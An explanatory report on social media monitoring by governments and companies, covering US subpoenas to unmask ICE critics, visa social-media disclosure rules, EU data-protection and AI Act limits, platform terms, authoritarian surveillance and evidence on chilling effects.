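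Prosecutors have since turned to grand juries, the panels that investigate possible crimes in secret. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* cites a May 2026 Bloomberg Law report that the Justice Department had demanded the names, addresses and banking details of at least two ICE critics from Reddit and X. Common Dreams' *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics* (2026) reports that the ACLU sued over the practice in late November. Buchanan's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that the group counts dozens of such subpoenas and accuses prosecutors of passing the critics' details to ICE investigators. At the start of December, the request for a court order was only days old.

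The government's best argument for identifying anonymous posters is that investigators often can't judge a threat until they know who made it. A post about an agent's home is more worrying if its author lives on the same street than if they live 3,000 miles away. This justifies a subpoena when the post itself looks like a threat. The argument is much weaker when officials have only an automated flag, because most flagged people are harmless and a critic who is identified by mistake can't become anonymous again.

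### Travellers and visa applicants

Since 2019, most people who need a visa for the United States have had to list their social media accounts. Visitors from the 42 countries in the visa-waiver programme, who apply online for a permit called an ESTA, can still choose whether to do so. In December 2025 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced that it would require them to give five years of social media. Van der Velde (2026), in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, checked the official records on 3 December 2026 and found that the agency had not taken the next formal step. CBP tried something similar in 2021 and 2022, but the White House budget office, which must approve such forms, made it keep the question optional.

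In comments opposing the plan, the Brennan Center for Justice (2026) put the number of applicants at about 14.5 million a year. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a tool that checked them all would wrongly flag about 145,000 travellers a year. A CBP official told a travel industry conference in May that the agency was reviewing about 2,000 public comments and considering a scaled-down version, according to Travel Weekly's *U.S. considers revised approach to social media screening of foreign travelers* (2026). Van der Velde explains that the questions a visitor faces in this version would depend on their earlier answers. This would fit the necessity test better than asking everyone.

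The State Department has gone further with visas. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) reports that since 1 October foreign journalists, along with Canadian and Mexican professionals, have had to set all their profiles to "public" when they apply. Students and many skilled workers already had to. This weakens the argument that people choose to make their posts public, because these applicants do so only to get a visa. A department spokesperson told Reuters' *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026) that the vetting ensures applicants are eligible under US law. Morrow (2026) argues in *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* that disclosure rules affect fundamental First Amendment rights, and that the public is entitled to know why the government adopted them.

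People outside the country have weaker claims to those rights than residents, but the government can still lose in court. EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* describes how Judge Boasberg temporarily blocked a visa policy aimed at people who study misinformation, check facts or moderate content, because it appeared to single out people who favour more moderation.

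### Europe's rules on public posts

In the European Union, a public post remains personal data if someone can link it to its author. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies to companies as well as governments, and an operator needs a legal basis before collecting posts. It must collect no more data than it needs, delete the data when it no longer needs it, and tell people about the processing. If writing to each person would take disproportionate effort, it can publish a notice instead.

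The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information that reveals someone's political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. An operator may process it only if an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", so the water company could probably record that a resident posted "I'm voting against fluoride" on a public account. It would still need a legal basis and a purpose, and it couldn't assume that the exception covers everything else it might infer about the resident's politics.

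The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exception narrowly. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that visiting a website or using its buttons doesn't make sensitive data public unless the user has clearly chosen to show it to everyone. It also held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. So a classifier that wrongly labels a resident as an opponent of the government has still processed political data, and the operator can't use its inaccuracy as a defence. In 2024 the court ruled that Meta couldn't use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, for advertising just because he had mentioned his orientation at a public event.

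Regulators have applied these rules to social media monitoring. From 2017 the EU's asylum office searched social media for posts about migration routes and smugglers, and sent weekly reports to governments and EU institutions. To write the reports, staff had to read posts by identifiable people, many of them refugees. In November 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the office had no adequate legal basis for this, even though the reports named no one, and ordered it to stop.

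In January 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit group, €2,700 and one researcher €1,200 over a study of tweets about the Benalla affair, a French political scandal. The study sorted more than 3,300 accounts by political leaning, a task close to sentiment analysis, to see whether the tweets were part of a coordinated campaign. After critics questioned the results, the researchers published their raw data online, covering about 55,000 accounts. Some of the files included details of people's religion or sexual orientation from their profiles. The authority accepted that the study had a legitimate aim and that the researchers did not have to notify each author beforehand, but it objected to their publishing the files without protecting the authors' identities. Monitoring teams can reduce this risk by keeping political labels separate from account names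 and never sharing a file that contains both.

The EU's AI Act regulates "emotion recognition" and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, but these rules do not cover sentiment analysis of text. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The rules therefore apply to a tool that judges anger from faces in videos. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain that they also apply to a tool that infers emotion from the rhythm of keystrokes, but not to one that infers it from written text. Text tools may still come under the Act's separate rules for policing and migration, and the GDPR applies to them in any case.

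### What the platforms forbid

Platforms can cut off a monitoring company's data faster than a court can. In October 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published records about Geofeedia, a tool that let police search for posts by location. The Verge's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon* reports that officers used it to track people protesting against police brutality. Geofeedia's marketing described how Baltimore police ran photographs from social media through facial recognition during the unrest of 2015, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them in the crowd. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter withdrew the company's access to their data, and within weeks it had laid off about half its staff.

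The platforms then tightened their terms. Meta forbids developers to use its data for surveillance, which it defines to include processing data about people, groups or events for law enforcement or national security. X forbids developers to use its data to track individual users or to monitor protests, and restricts them from inferring sensitive facts about a user, such as health or political affiliation. It lets them analyze totals if they store no personal data. The water company could therefore count posts for and against fluoride, but it would risk breaking X's rules if it kept a list of the customers who opposed it.

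These terms bind companies that take data through official channels, but they don't stop an officer from opening a public page in a browser. Enforcement also depends on the platforms noticing a breach and being willing to act on it. In 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr, a company with access to Twitter's full feed, had sent police alerts about the protests after the killing of George Floyd. Dataminr maintained that it supplied news alerts, not surveillance. Other companies avoid official channels. Meta sued Voyager Labs in January 2023, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users.

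### Monitoring by authoritarian states

Where courts don't restrain the police, governments can use the same tools to imprison people for what they post. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, found in its 2019 report on internet freedom that at least 40 of the 65 countries it studied had advanced programmes for monitoring social media, and that 47 of the 65 had arrested people for political, social or religious speech online. Vietnam had announced a unit to sort millions of posts, and Iran had tens of thousands of volunteers reporting on what others wrote. Freedom House also gave examples from democracies, including the United States. It counted programmes but didn't measure their results, and language models have made the sorting far cheaper in the seven years since.

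In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and arrested him days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of his one-man protest. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, but Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights the year before.

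OpenAI has found customers who wanted its help to build social media monitoring tools. In February 2025 it reported banning a group of accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for one. According to the pitches, the tool searched X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit for discussion of protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, apparently working for a government client, who wanted help planning a tool to scan Western platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The company could not confirm that any government had used either tool, and the tools did not appear to run on its models. OpenAI sees only its own customers' requests, so its reports would not cover people who run a free model on their own computers.

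### Whether people post less when someone is watching

Most objections to monitoring assume that it discourages people from speaking. The largest recent set of figures on this comes from the unions' lawsuit, which drew on surveys of their own members. The government's lawyers summarised the results in their motion.

| Union | Responses | Already knew of the monitoring | Of those, changed what they did online | Noncitizens who did so |
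|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Automobile Workers | Over 1,000 | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 |
| Communications Workers of America | 223 | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 |

Across the three surveys, 264 of 320 noncitizens, or about 83 percent, had changed their behaviour. Members most often cut back on criticism of the Trump administration. Some also avoided union rallies, and according to EFF, one did not report unpaid wages for fear of attracting attention.

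We can't tell from these figures how common the effect is. The teachers' union has over 1.8 million members, so fewer than one in a thousand responded, and worried members were probably more likely to respond. The percentages also exclude respondents who hadn't heard of the monitoring, and counting all 1,655 responses lowers the teachers' figure from 33 to 20 percent. But a union needs only one member with a credible fear to sue on its members' behalf, and the three unions described 23 such members, all anonymously.

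Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to answer. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff published a study of 255 people who saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Some first saw a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to comment or share when they thought most others disagreed with them, mainly if they believed government monitoring was justified, but it did not silence people in general. Participants only imagined posting, so the study shows what they expected to do, and the sample was too small to measure modest effects.

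Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017 to see what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known people for criticising the government online. The prisoners mostly stopped criticising it after their release, but their followers became more likely to criticise the ruling family and call for a change of regime. Other prominent critics carried on as before. The study covers famous prisoners whose arrests attracted attention, and it can't measure the effect on people who had stopped posting before the study period.

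Outsiders can't count the posts that people decide not to write. Facebook could come closer, because it could detect when users typed something and then didn't publish it. In 2013 Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer reported that 71 percent of 3.9 million users had done this at least once in 17 days. Most of them probably had ordinary reasons, such as thinking of a better wording or worrying about what a relative would say. A rise in that figure after news of a monitoring programme would be much better evidence than a survey that monitoring discourages people from posting, but only the platforms could measure it.

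When monitoring discourages people from posting, it can also make the tool's figures misleading. In the water company's calm month, 600 of 6,000 posts were negative. Suppose the company starts writing to customers who complain, some of them find this alarming, and a third of the complaints stop. The true share of negative posts falls from 10 percent to 6.9 percent, or 400 of 5,800. Managers would read this as an improvement in service, and staff could not discover the mistake by labelling a sample of the remaining posts, however carefully they did it.
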